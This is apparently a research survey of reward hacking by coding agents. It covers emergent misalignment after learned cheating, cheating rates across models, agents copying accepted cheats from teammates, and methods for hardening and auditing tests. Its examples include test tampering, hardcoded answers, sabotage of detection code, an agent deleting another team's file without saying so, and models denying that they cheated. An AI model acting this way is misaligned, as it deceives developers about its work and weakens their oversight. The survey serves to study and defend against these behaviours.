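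*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers, at Anthropic, used coding environments from the company's real training that they knew could be exploited. The shortcuts were early exits, altered test reports and objects that count as equal to anything. The researchers first told the model about these shortcuts, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents describing them, to make sure it would try them. The model then learned to use them during ordinary reinforcement learning.

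As its cheating increased, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. It also cooperated with fictional attackers and reasoned about hiding its real goals. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

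MacDiarmid and colleagues chose exploitable environments and taught the model the shortcuts, so their experiment doesn't show how often normal training goes wrong this way. The effect also depended on how the training prompt described the shortcuts, which is the basis of a remedy called inoculation prompting.

The Qwen team's agent found its shortcut without such help. Its training tasks were real bugs with published fixes, and the team had removed the obvious ways to look those fixes up. Later in training, as the agent became more capable, it found new ways to retrieve the fixes instead of writing its own. Agents need the internet to install packages and read documentation, so the team blocked suspicious commands instead of cutting off access. A manual inspection of the agent's runs suggested that this almost eliminated the behaviour. With the block in place, the average run grew from 50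 to 130 turns during training, as the agent learned to work on a problem for longer.

A retrieved fix is usually correct, so in this case training reinforced a shortcut rather than wrong code. Separately, the Qwen team used agents to build training environments, and some of those agents took shortcuts that produced broken checks. The report describes filtering these out automatically.

### Wrong fixes in training data

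Many developers also train models to imitate runs that passed the tests, which favours shortcuts for the same reason. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts with the same numbers as before. Its 990 honest attempts produce 99 passes, and its 10 shortcuts produce 9. Shortcuts are 1% of the attempts but 8.3% of the runs the developer keeps. If the next model copies that mixture exactly and the developer repeats the process, shortcuts rise to 45% of the kept runs and then 88%. Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by q/p, which is 9 here.

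The 873 patches in Rajan's audit of training data came from SWE-smith, a collection of this kind. Its developers had fine-tuned a model on 5,016 such runs. Rajan found that 169 of the 873 patches gave a different answer from the gold patch on an input that the bug report described. A reviewing model judged 91 of these differences harmless and 18 unclear. That left the 60 wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the patches.

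Two other collections had lower rates. In R2E-Gym, 26 of 485 patches (5.4%) were wrong fixes, including one that set a cookie for every subdomain even though the user had turned that option off. In Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong fixes. Models made all the judgements. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples leave out patches identical to the gold patch, so the rates for all the rewarded patches in those collections would probably be slightly lower.

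Most of the wrong fixes in the Nvidia set were incomplete or broke something else, rather than being obvious tricks. The audit also doesn't show that they harmed the models trained on them. Testing for harm would require training one model on the flawed tests and another on better ones, then comparing the two.

### An experiment in which weak tests did little harm

Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran such an experiment after Rajan had called for one in the first version of the audit. Zhang used 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark to train two copies of a small coding model. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

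After 400 training steps, the model trained on the stronger tests was 0.20 percentage points better on new problems than the one trained on the weak tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a negligible difference. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. They accepted 2,821 answers that the stronger tests rejected, and close to half of these were actually wrong. However, the untrained model had already been making the same mistakes, and the share of wrong answers earning rewards didn't grow during training, either in this model or in two other small ones.

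The two-strategy model can explain this. Once written, a correct program passes the weak tests every time, and so does a wrong one that happens to fit them. p and q therefore both equal 1, and training favours neither. The result could be different on tasks where correct programs are much harder to write than wrong ones that pass. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the problems were short, and the models could not tamper with test files or settings.

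EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has also reported difficulty getting models to reward hack when it wanted to study the behaviour. We would expect this if the models rarely tried the shortcuts. It's a reason to doubt that every training run with an exploitable test will produce a cheating model, but it's less reassuring about a model that has already learned the tricks from documents or other agents.

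### Do more capable models cheat more?

A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, which raises p. It can also think of more shortcuts and carry them out more reliably, which raises π_s and q. The net effect could go either way. Developers also tend to give better models harder tasks, which lowers p.

The evidence conflicts too. Zhong and colleagues found some of the highest cheating rates on ImpossibleBench among the strongest models of 2025. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests, though much of that gap came from unfinished programs rather than cheating. Rajan's stronger attacker found wrong patches for more tasks than the weaker one, but both were told to cheat, so the comparison measures how well they can cheat rather than how inclined they are to do it.

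By December 2026, the differences between developers in how often their agents cheated were larger than any simple trend with capability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table shows 8 of the tracker's 20 models. InternetUA reported the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
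|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than test tampering. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programs don't have to be rebuilt from scratch. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

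Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in many of them, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the rest. In the second case, a developer whose work resembled that scenario would see a much higher rate.

Tests on hacking tasks gave much higher rates. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, reports in *Every Model Cheats* (2026) that 21 of 22 models cheated and that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, often by looking up a published solution. The 37.1% figure comes from runs without an added instruction against cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks. All five cheated and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Both sets of results date from July 2026, before several of the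 models in Gray Swan's table came out. The tasks also differ, so the gap doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

### Agents copy shortcuts that others got away with

A shortcut can also spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid describes 17 experiments in which agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems whose tests contained one wrong expected value. Every agent had instructions not to special-case or bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Most experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

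In one experiment, agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected according to the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves. The records came from real teammates, so a record with only honest work probably belonged to a problem on which agents seldom cheated anyway. Vaid dealt with this in later experiments by controlling what went into the record. One of them gave these results:

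| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

A single example therefore had a large effect, though for Luna the effect was smaller than the difference between 94% and 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

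Agents seem to treat the accepted label partly as permission. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but only 4 of 68 did without that sentence. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 13.7% of cheating agents called their cheat normal practice after a message from a cheating peer, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent.

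The example also shows agents a method that works, which permission alone does not. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings helped more when they came early. When an honest agent warned its teammates about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of them cheated, compared with 82% who cheated after the same warning when the record already listed the cheat as accepted.

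These agents' weights never changed, so the effect depended on what they could read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Training could make the effect last. If a developer later trained a model on the accepted runs from such a team, training would start with a shortcut that most of the team had used, rather than one that an agent working alone had tried 7% of the time.

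## Does strengthening the tests help?

Adding tests is the obvious remedy for wrong code that passes, since testing a second coupon was enough to expose the SPRING10 branch. Program repair researchers tried it on GenProg and its successors, and benchmark maintainers are now trying it on agents. How well it works depends on when the new tests run and where their expected answers come from.

### Filtering finished patches and steering a search

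A developer can use new tests as a filter, running them on patches that already exist. If A(T) is the set of patches that pass the tests T, then adding the tests N can only shrink it or leave it as it was:

A(T ∪ N) ⊆ A(T)

Wu and colleagues point out that this holds as long as the patches stay the same and repeated runs give the same verdicts. A filter can't produce a correct patch. Whether the patches it removes are wrong depends on the expected answers in N.

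A developer can also give the new tests to the repair tool and let it search again. The tool may then reject a wrong patch it would have accepted and go on to find a correct one, but it may also find a different wrong patch or run out of time. Wu and colleagues describe one experiment in which larger test suites reduced overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct fixes, because running the tests took time the tool could have spent trying patches.

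### GenProg with corrected checks

After finding that most of GenProg's patches were wrong, Qi and colleagues asked whether better tests would have led it to correct ones. They corrected the PHP harness and rewrote the 73 libtiff scripts that had checked only the exit code, so that they compared the images or their metadata with the correct output. They also added tests that exposed the wrong patches, then reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced a wrong patch.

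GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, one in libtiff and one in the web server lighttpd. All 13 passed the stronger tests but were wrong. When the researchers wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, it found no patches.

Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg may fail to find a correct patch either because its random search is too inefficient or because the programs it can build by deleting and copying statements don't include one. SPR, which can also write new conditions, could have built a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches.

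A developer is better off with no patch than with a wrong one that somebody might merge. But the stronger tests didn't make GenProg any better at repairing programs. Stronger tests can help a language model more, because it can write almost any fix. Even so, in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, some patches passed only after the model revised them against a test, and more than half of those were wrong.

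### Generated tests that preserve the fault

Writing tests by hand is slow. Tools can generate thousands, but many of them take the expected answers from the current program, faults included. Here is what such a tool would record from the shop's original code:

| Generated test | Recorded answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| VIP20 on 30 March | accept | accept |
| VIP20 on 31 March | refuse | accept |
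| VIP20 on 1 April | refuse | refuse |

The tests for 30 March and 1 April would catch a patch that broke the comparison in some other way, but the test for 31 March passes only if the code has the fault.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) presents UnsatGuided, a method meant to keep useful generated tests and discard the others. It works with Nopol, a tool that repairs faulty conditions in Java programs by turning the tests into logical constraints and using a solver to find a condition that satisfies all of them. UnsatGuided adds generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. It keeps the new test if Nopol still finds a patch within a time limit and otherwise drops it, on the theory that a test that records faulty behavior as correct will contradict the tests that people wrote.

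Whether a contradiction appears depends on what the solver can write. The shop's own test requires the program to accept SPRING10 on its last day, while the generated test requires it to refuse VIP20 on its last day. If the solver can only choose a comparison operator, it can't satisfy both tests, so UnsatGuided drops the generated one. But if the solver can also refer to the coupon's name, it can satisfy both by adding a branch for SPRING10. UnsatGuided then keeps the faulty test, which rules out the correct patch. A language model can write a branch like that for almost any pair of tests, so this method would probably catch few faulty tests if an agent wrote the patches.

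Yu and colleagues tried UnsatGuided on 224 Java bugs and looked at two kinds of overfitting: regressions, which break something that used to work, and incomplete fixes, which leave some of the faulty cases unrepaired. UnsatGuided reduced regressions in 16 of 19 cases. According to Wu and colleagues, it improved incomplete fixes in only two cases and made them worse in another two.

One would expect this from the coupon table. Tests generated from the current code record the right answers where the program already worked, so they can guard against deleted functionality. They can't define the repair, because the recorded answers are wrong or missing where the program was faulty.

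### Opad rejected many patches but gained few repairs

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes Opad, a filter that doesn't need expected outputs. Opad randomly varies existing test inputs and checks only for crashes and memory errors. A patched program fails if it crashes on an input that didn't crash the faulty program, or if it makes more memory errors than the faulty program.

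Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR, or 75%. But 248 of those rejected patches were for a single libtiff bug, for which Opad also rejected the correct patch. For the other bugs, it rejected 73 of 179 overfitting patches, or 41%.

Yang and colleagues also used Opad to steer SPR, which had correctly fixed 11 bugs without it. With the crash check alone, SPR fixed 12. The additional fix was for a libtiff bug where SPR had previously stopped at a wrong patch that disabled the code for handling malformed images. Opad's malformed images crashed that patch and the 12 other wrong patches that came before the correct one. Because a tool like SPR stops at the first patch that survives, a filter leads to a new repair only if the tool can build a correct patch and the filter rejects every wrong one before it.

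With the memory checks on as well, SPR kept the new repair but lost two others, ending with 10 fixed bugs, fewer than it had fixed alone. The 321 rejections come from this full set of checks. Opad sometimes rejects correct patches because a repaired program runs further than the faulty one did and can reach old bugs that the fault had hidden.

Opad would not help the shop, because a program that refuses a valid coupon doesn't crash. For 9 of the 45 bugs in the study, some of Opad's generated inputs made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, but Opad often had no way to tell which behaviour was right.

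### Stronger tests for agent benchmarks

*UTBoost* (2025) applied the same remedy to SWE-bench. It used a language model to write extra tests and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. It also found that the harness sometimes misread the log of a test run. *UTBoost* reports that correcting this alone changed the verdict on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks, and on 79 in SWE-bench Verified. Extra tests would not have fixed these errors, because the harness could have misread their results too.

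*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened far more tasks than UTBoost. It wrote tests using the gold patch, coverage measurements and deliberately broken versions of the code. In 251 of the 500 Verified tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that had previously passed, and scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. Each strengthened task cost about $5, compared with $80 for UTBoost.

Strengthened tests can reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues explain that the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on incidental details of the gold patch, the developers' own fix. In the shop's case, such a test might require the exact message "This coupon has expired" because the developers' fix displayed it, although nobody had asked for that wording. The researchers revised or removed these tests. The revised suite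 still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

Tests written by people have the same problem. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which models had performed inconsistently. According to Wu and colleagues, the reviewers found tests that demanded a particular implementation and tests for requirements that the bug report never mentioned. Rajan reports that the tests for at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82 tasks, rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks likely to be troublesome, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 tasks are still 16% of the benchmark's 500, even if the other 362 have no such fault. In a second audit, in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

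A task whose tests reject correct solutions resembles an ImpossibleBench task, because an agent that follows the description can pass only by luck or by cheating. Overly specific tests can therefore encourage the cheating that stronger tests are meant to prevent.

Repairing a benchmark by hand takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches was a 16-entry table of the queries that the tests used.

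### Checking the new tests by running them

A new test that should block a wrong patch has to meet two conditions. It must pass on a correct program and fail on the wrong one. Rajan examined how often model-written tests meet both, using 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 8 of which had accepted wrong patches in the audit. The procedure had five steps:

1. A model reads the wrong patch and writes tests that should fail on it.
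2. A script adds each test to the project's own test file and applies the gold patch.
3. The script runs the test. If it fails on the gold patch, the script discards it and asks the model for another. This step is the gate.
4. A second model, the judge, reads each remaining test and votes three times on whether it would block the wrong patch.
5. If the task's overall quality score then passes a threshold, the procedure marks the task as repaired.

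The model wrote 111 tests, 6 of which crashed or did not run. Of the other 105, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. The tests Rajan examined more closely had ordinary mistakes. One asserted that a Django function decodes special characters, when it is meant to encode them.

The procedure relies on the judge's opinion of whether a test would block a wrong patch, and never runs the test on that patch. Rajan ran those tests afterwards. Across three versions of the experiment that used the gate, he could check 42 cases in which the judge had said that a test would block the patch. The judge was wrong in 16 of them (38%), and in each of those, both the gold patch and the wrong patch passed the test. In the shop example, a test of VIP20 on 30 March would also fail to block the SPRING10 branch, since both that branch and the correct program pass it.

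Without the gate, the judge classified 7 of the 8 faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. With the gate, the judge classified 5 as repaired, and running the tests confirmed 2. The second comparison is less reliable because a file mix-up led the model to write most of its tests against different patches from the ones in the audit.

Rajan's remedy is to run every new test on the wrong patch too, and to count a crashed or skipped test as a failure. A later version of the procedure did this on a larger scale, for 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data. For 290 of them, it produced a test that the reference patch passed and the wrong patch failed. Each of these tests is certain to block only the patch it was written for, so other wrong patches may still pass.

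Running the tests on the gold patch also can't reveal that a test is too specific. The gold patch passes the test for "This coupon has expired" because the message in the test came from that patch. Finding such a test requires a second correct solution that works differently.

### Attacking and repairing tests in turn

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic procedure with three agents to strengthen tests. The hacker tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task. The fixer changes the tests to block that attack. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

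An early experiment on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code, shows why the solver matters. To save money, the researchers checked each change against a fixed reference solution instead of a new one from an agent. The success rate of known attacks fell from 62% to 0%. But the fixer had also blocked a standard way of loading custom GPU code, which the task instructions recommended. The reference solution didn't use that method, so it still passed. By the end, the tests rejected every honest solution. Loosening two of the new defences brought the pass rate for honest solutions back above 90% without letting the attacks through again.

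On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with an agent as the solver, attack success fell from 39% to 17%. Honest passes also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, because tests that accept one honest solution can still reject others. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added checks that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The checks blocked a cheat but also rejected honest solutions that had legitimately changed the calculation.

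*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds more protection for honest solutions. An agent reviews each change to the tests, a script replays known legitimate solutions, and a solver attempts the task from scratch. In one case, the changed tests accepted all 11 replayed solutions but rejected a new one that needed an extra file, so the fixer had to revise the change. Without these three safeguards, the honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%.

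They also moved the grading into an isolated copy of the environment that the agent can't modify. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ran the repair loop, and then Claude Opus 5 attacked the results. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Attacking again after each repair mattered because a repair can leave another weakness open. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 attacks per task and let the fixer respond to them all at once, with the same safeguards, the rate was 24.5%. The loop brought the rate down to 18.3% after two rounds, but the last ten rounds lowered it by only one percentage point.

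Some tasks can't be fixed by strengthening the tests. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two.

### Stronger tests need a protected environment

Zeng and colleagues also ran the repair loop without isolating the grading, so the two remedies can be compared. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on the same 102 tasks.

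| Version of the tasks | Attacks that succeeded | With published attacks as hints | When it could read the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated grading only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repair loop only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The repair loop did little against published attacks until the researchers isolated the grading. Zhong and colleagues also found little benefit without isolation. They tried eight published attacks on Terminal-Bench, all of which interfered with the environment or the software that the tests rely on, and the attacks' success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

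Stronger tests can catch special-casing and deleted functionality, but only after the developer has restored the original tests, environment and harness. The same was true of the coupon test whose clock had been set back.

Isolation had the opposite weakness. An attacker that could read the tests still succeeded 96.1% of the time, because it could write output to suit them. With both remedies together, it still succeeded 63.1% of the time. Developers usually let coding agents read the tests, so the results for this attacker may be the most relevant to ordinary work.

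Stronger tests in an unprotected environment could even make training worse. In the two-strategy model, the shortcut's advantage is q − p, where q is the pass rate of tampering and p is the pass rate of honest work. If stronger tests reduced p from 0.5 to 0.2 while q stayed at 0.9, the advantage would grow from 0.4 to 0.7. Zeng and colleagues leave experiments on training with hardened tasks to future work, so this remains a prediction.

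## Checking a patch after it has passed

Besides strengthening the tests an agent works against, a developer can check the finished patch against evidence that wasn't used to produce it. Program repair researchers built several checks of this kind in the late 2010s. Their repair tools changed only source code, so the checks covered only how the code behaved.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

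Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same input and reports any difference in their output. One version contains the patch being checked, and the other is a reference, usually the program with the gold patch. For the coupon, the reference would be the program with `<=`. Given VIP20 on 31 March, the reference accepts the coupon and the program with the SPRING10 branch rejects it. The reference supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write it down. The main difficulty is finding an input on which the two programs differ.

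Wu and colleagues describe an early tool, DiffTGen, that generates inputs to reveal differences in behavior and relies on an oracle to decide whether a difference is a fault. It found fault-exposing tests for 39 of 79 possibly wrong patches. The other 40 stayed unresolved, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) assessed 638 patches that 14 repair tools had produced for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. They generated random tests and used the output of the developers' fixed programs as the expected results. Earlier work had labelled 381 of the patches as overfitting, and the random tests exposed 274 of them (72%).

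The tests also disagreed with 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those labels were wrong and the other six disagreements were false alarms. Some came from inputs the program was never meant to handle, and others from imperfections in the developers' own fix. Human labels are evidently fallible too. In another study that Wu and colleagues summarise, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements per patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

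When checking a patch, choosing the right input matters more than running many. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. They compared each repair with the old program running on the old version. In the main experiment, models chose repairs from a fixed menu, so the researchers could test every wrong repair on it. A check on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the upgrade's release notes, cut that to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only about 1% of correct repairs. The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs. Among the few wrong programs that ran cleanly, the share accepted fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

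### When a difference is not a mistake

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) applied differential testing to agents' patches. In their PatchDiff audit, 68 of 877 passing patches failed when the researchers ran all of each project's tests.

PatchDiff looks for faults those tests miss. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, gives a language model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. To screen out flaky tests, PatchDiff runs each candidate 20 times on each version and keeps it only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least once.

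PatchDiff found a difference from the gold patch in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and the projects' own tests had missed 215 of those. Of the 77 that the researchers examined by hand, 22 were wrong, 4 were right and 51 remained undecided.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation off, SymPy rejected points with ordinary coordinates and wrongly reported that the coordinates were imaginary. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted invalid points as well as ordinary ones. GenProg's supposed repair of libtiff had similarly removed its overflow check.

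One of the undecided patches was for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that prevented certain figures from being saved. The agent's patch made saving work by dropping the figure's link to its drawing canvas, but the link was still empty after the figure was loaded. With the developers' fix, the canvas was available after loading. The bug report didn't specify whether it should be, so the reviewers had no basis for calling either behaviour wrong.

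Of the 77 patches in the sample, 21 differed from the developers' patches because they made an extra change, and only 4 because they left one out. Faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

Differential testing is therefore also useful for finding questions about agents' patches, but someone who knows the requirement still has to judge most of the differences it finds. The shop's owner could settle a question about coupons in a minute, while outside researchers often can't settle it from a two-paragraph bug report.

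### Checking against the written request

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that last judgement. Their method takes the requirements from the task description and uses the gold patch only to confirm that a test is valid.

An audit agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the agent's patch, one with the gold patch and one with neither. Tests that pass in the third copy pass without any repair, so they can't show whether the patch works. The audit agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for ones that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. Each test must pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's. A reviewing agent then checks each test against the description alone and rejects it if it requires something the description doesn't. For example, it should reject a test for the exact words "This coupon has expired"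 if the description doesn't specify them, even though the developers' program displays them.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

Four-fifths of the refuted patches came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure mostly reflects that one benchmark. The result is still striking because DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak ones.

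Some of the refuted patches are plainly broken. One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, record each album's image files in a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the program to use the column but never created it. The benchmark ran a single test, which checked that the program could list the image files in a folder. Navidrome's existing database tests fail on this patch with the message "no such column", but the benchmark didn't run them.

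In another case, the library catalogue Open Library needed to report how many notes it had failed to move because of a conflict. The official test had only one conflict, and the agent's code reported one failure however many there were. It also didn't move the notes that could have been moved. Yao and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent meant to exploit the test, partly because the request itself referred to recording "one failure".

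Unstated requirements are harder to judge. TestJack counts a violation of one only if at least half of the models with passing patches met the requirement, on the assumption that a reader could then have inferred it. The rule is meant for tasks like one on Textual, a toolkit for text-based interfaces. The request introduced a flag for whether a log window is "following the end" but didn't say what the flag should mean when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 patches implemented one reading, and the gold patch implemented the other. Under the rule, this counts as a flaw in the request, but the same rule can also excuse violations of a clear requirement that most models ignored.

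Language models wrote the tests and decided what the requests required, so the 34.4% rate should not be read as confirmed by people. The verdicts also depend on the audit procedure. A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It costs about 85% less than the full audit and finds 72.4% of the patches that the full audit refuted, but about half of the patches it refutes had survived the full audit. The researchers attribute this disagreement mainly to vague requests. Each refutation comes with a test that a sceptical developer can run.

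Reading the patch before writing tests seems to help. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS, which writes its tests before seeing any agent's patch, caught only 9.9% of the patches that the full audit had refuted. That comparison favours TestJack because it treats TestJack's own verdicts as the standard.

### Comparing how the program runs

Most of these methods need a gold patch, a known correct fix that benchmarks include but developers using an agent usually lack. Some checks therefore use only the faulty program, its tests and the agent's patch.

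PATCH-SIM compares execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes during a run. It assumes that a correct repair changes how the program runs on tests that used to fail and leaves it nearly unchanged on tests that already passed. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, reports these average distances between the traces before and after a patch, where zero means no change:

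| Patches | Tests that already passed | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Incorrect | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The change on failing tests was 9.5 times the change on passing ones for correct patches, but only 1.3 times for incorrect patches. The method also generates extra inputs without expected outputs. A companion rule, TEST-SIM, labels each one as likely passing or failing by finding an existing test with a similar trace.

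The coupon example shows how that guess can go wrong. The faulty program runs the same steps on the coupon's last valid day, when it should accept the coupon, and on the day after, when it should refuse it. If the only existing test is the failing one for 31 March, TEST-SIM will probably classify a new input for 1 April as failing too. Under PATCH-SIM, the behaviour on 1 April should then change, so a patch that accepts expired coupons looks like a good repair.

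PATCH-SIM removed 62 of 110 wrong patches from repair tools and kept all 29 correct ones. It did worse on patches written by developers, rejecting 16 of 194 (8.2%), including valid repairs that reorganised the program's control flow. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) criticised the choice of test data but called the idea promising and asked for broader experiments.

Wu and colleagues describe a later, broader study that ran nine patch checkers on 1,988 passing patches from another repair tool, PraPR. Only 83 of the patches were correct. Checkers based on similarity or machine learning were less accurate on these patches than on earlier ones, and checkers that ran the program rejected some correct patches.

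PATCH-SIM would have been less useful on PraPR's patches even if it had again kept every correct patch and removed 62 of every 110 wrong ones. In its original sample, 77 patches survived, and 29 of them (38%) were correct. Among PraPR's patches, about 914 would have survived, and only 9% of those would have been correct. A checker's results on one tool's patches are therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be on another's.

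Coding agents are a bigger departure than PraPR was. They often restructure code for good reasons, which changes the traces of passing tests. But their special cases can meet PATCH-SIM's criteria for a correct patch, as the SPRING10 branch does by changing the one failing run and almost nothing else.

### Three detectors on short problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three other checks on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench: held-out tests, a record of changes to the test files, and a language model as judge. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit all four. The held-out tests were 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. The judge saw only the problem and the finished solution.

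For nine of the problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the input 1 the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). Agents hardcoded answers for 22 to 44% of these nine problems. On the other 145, outright cheating was rare. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 hardcoded answers in 2.1%, Codex with GPT-5 did so in 0.7%, and Gemini CLI edited the test script in 0.7%. More often, on 20.7% of the problems, Claude Code wrote a "heuristic" solution, such as one that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for large ones.

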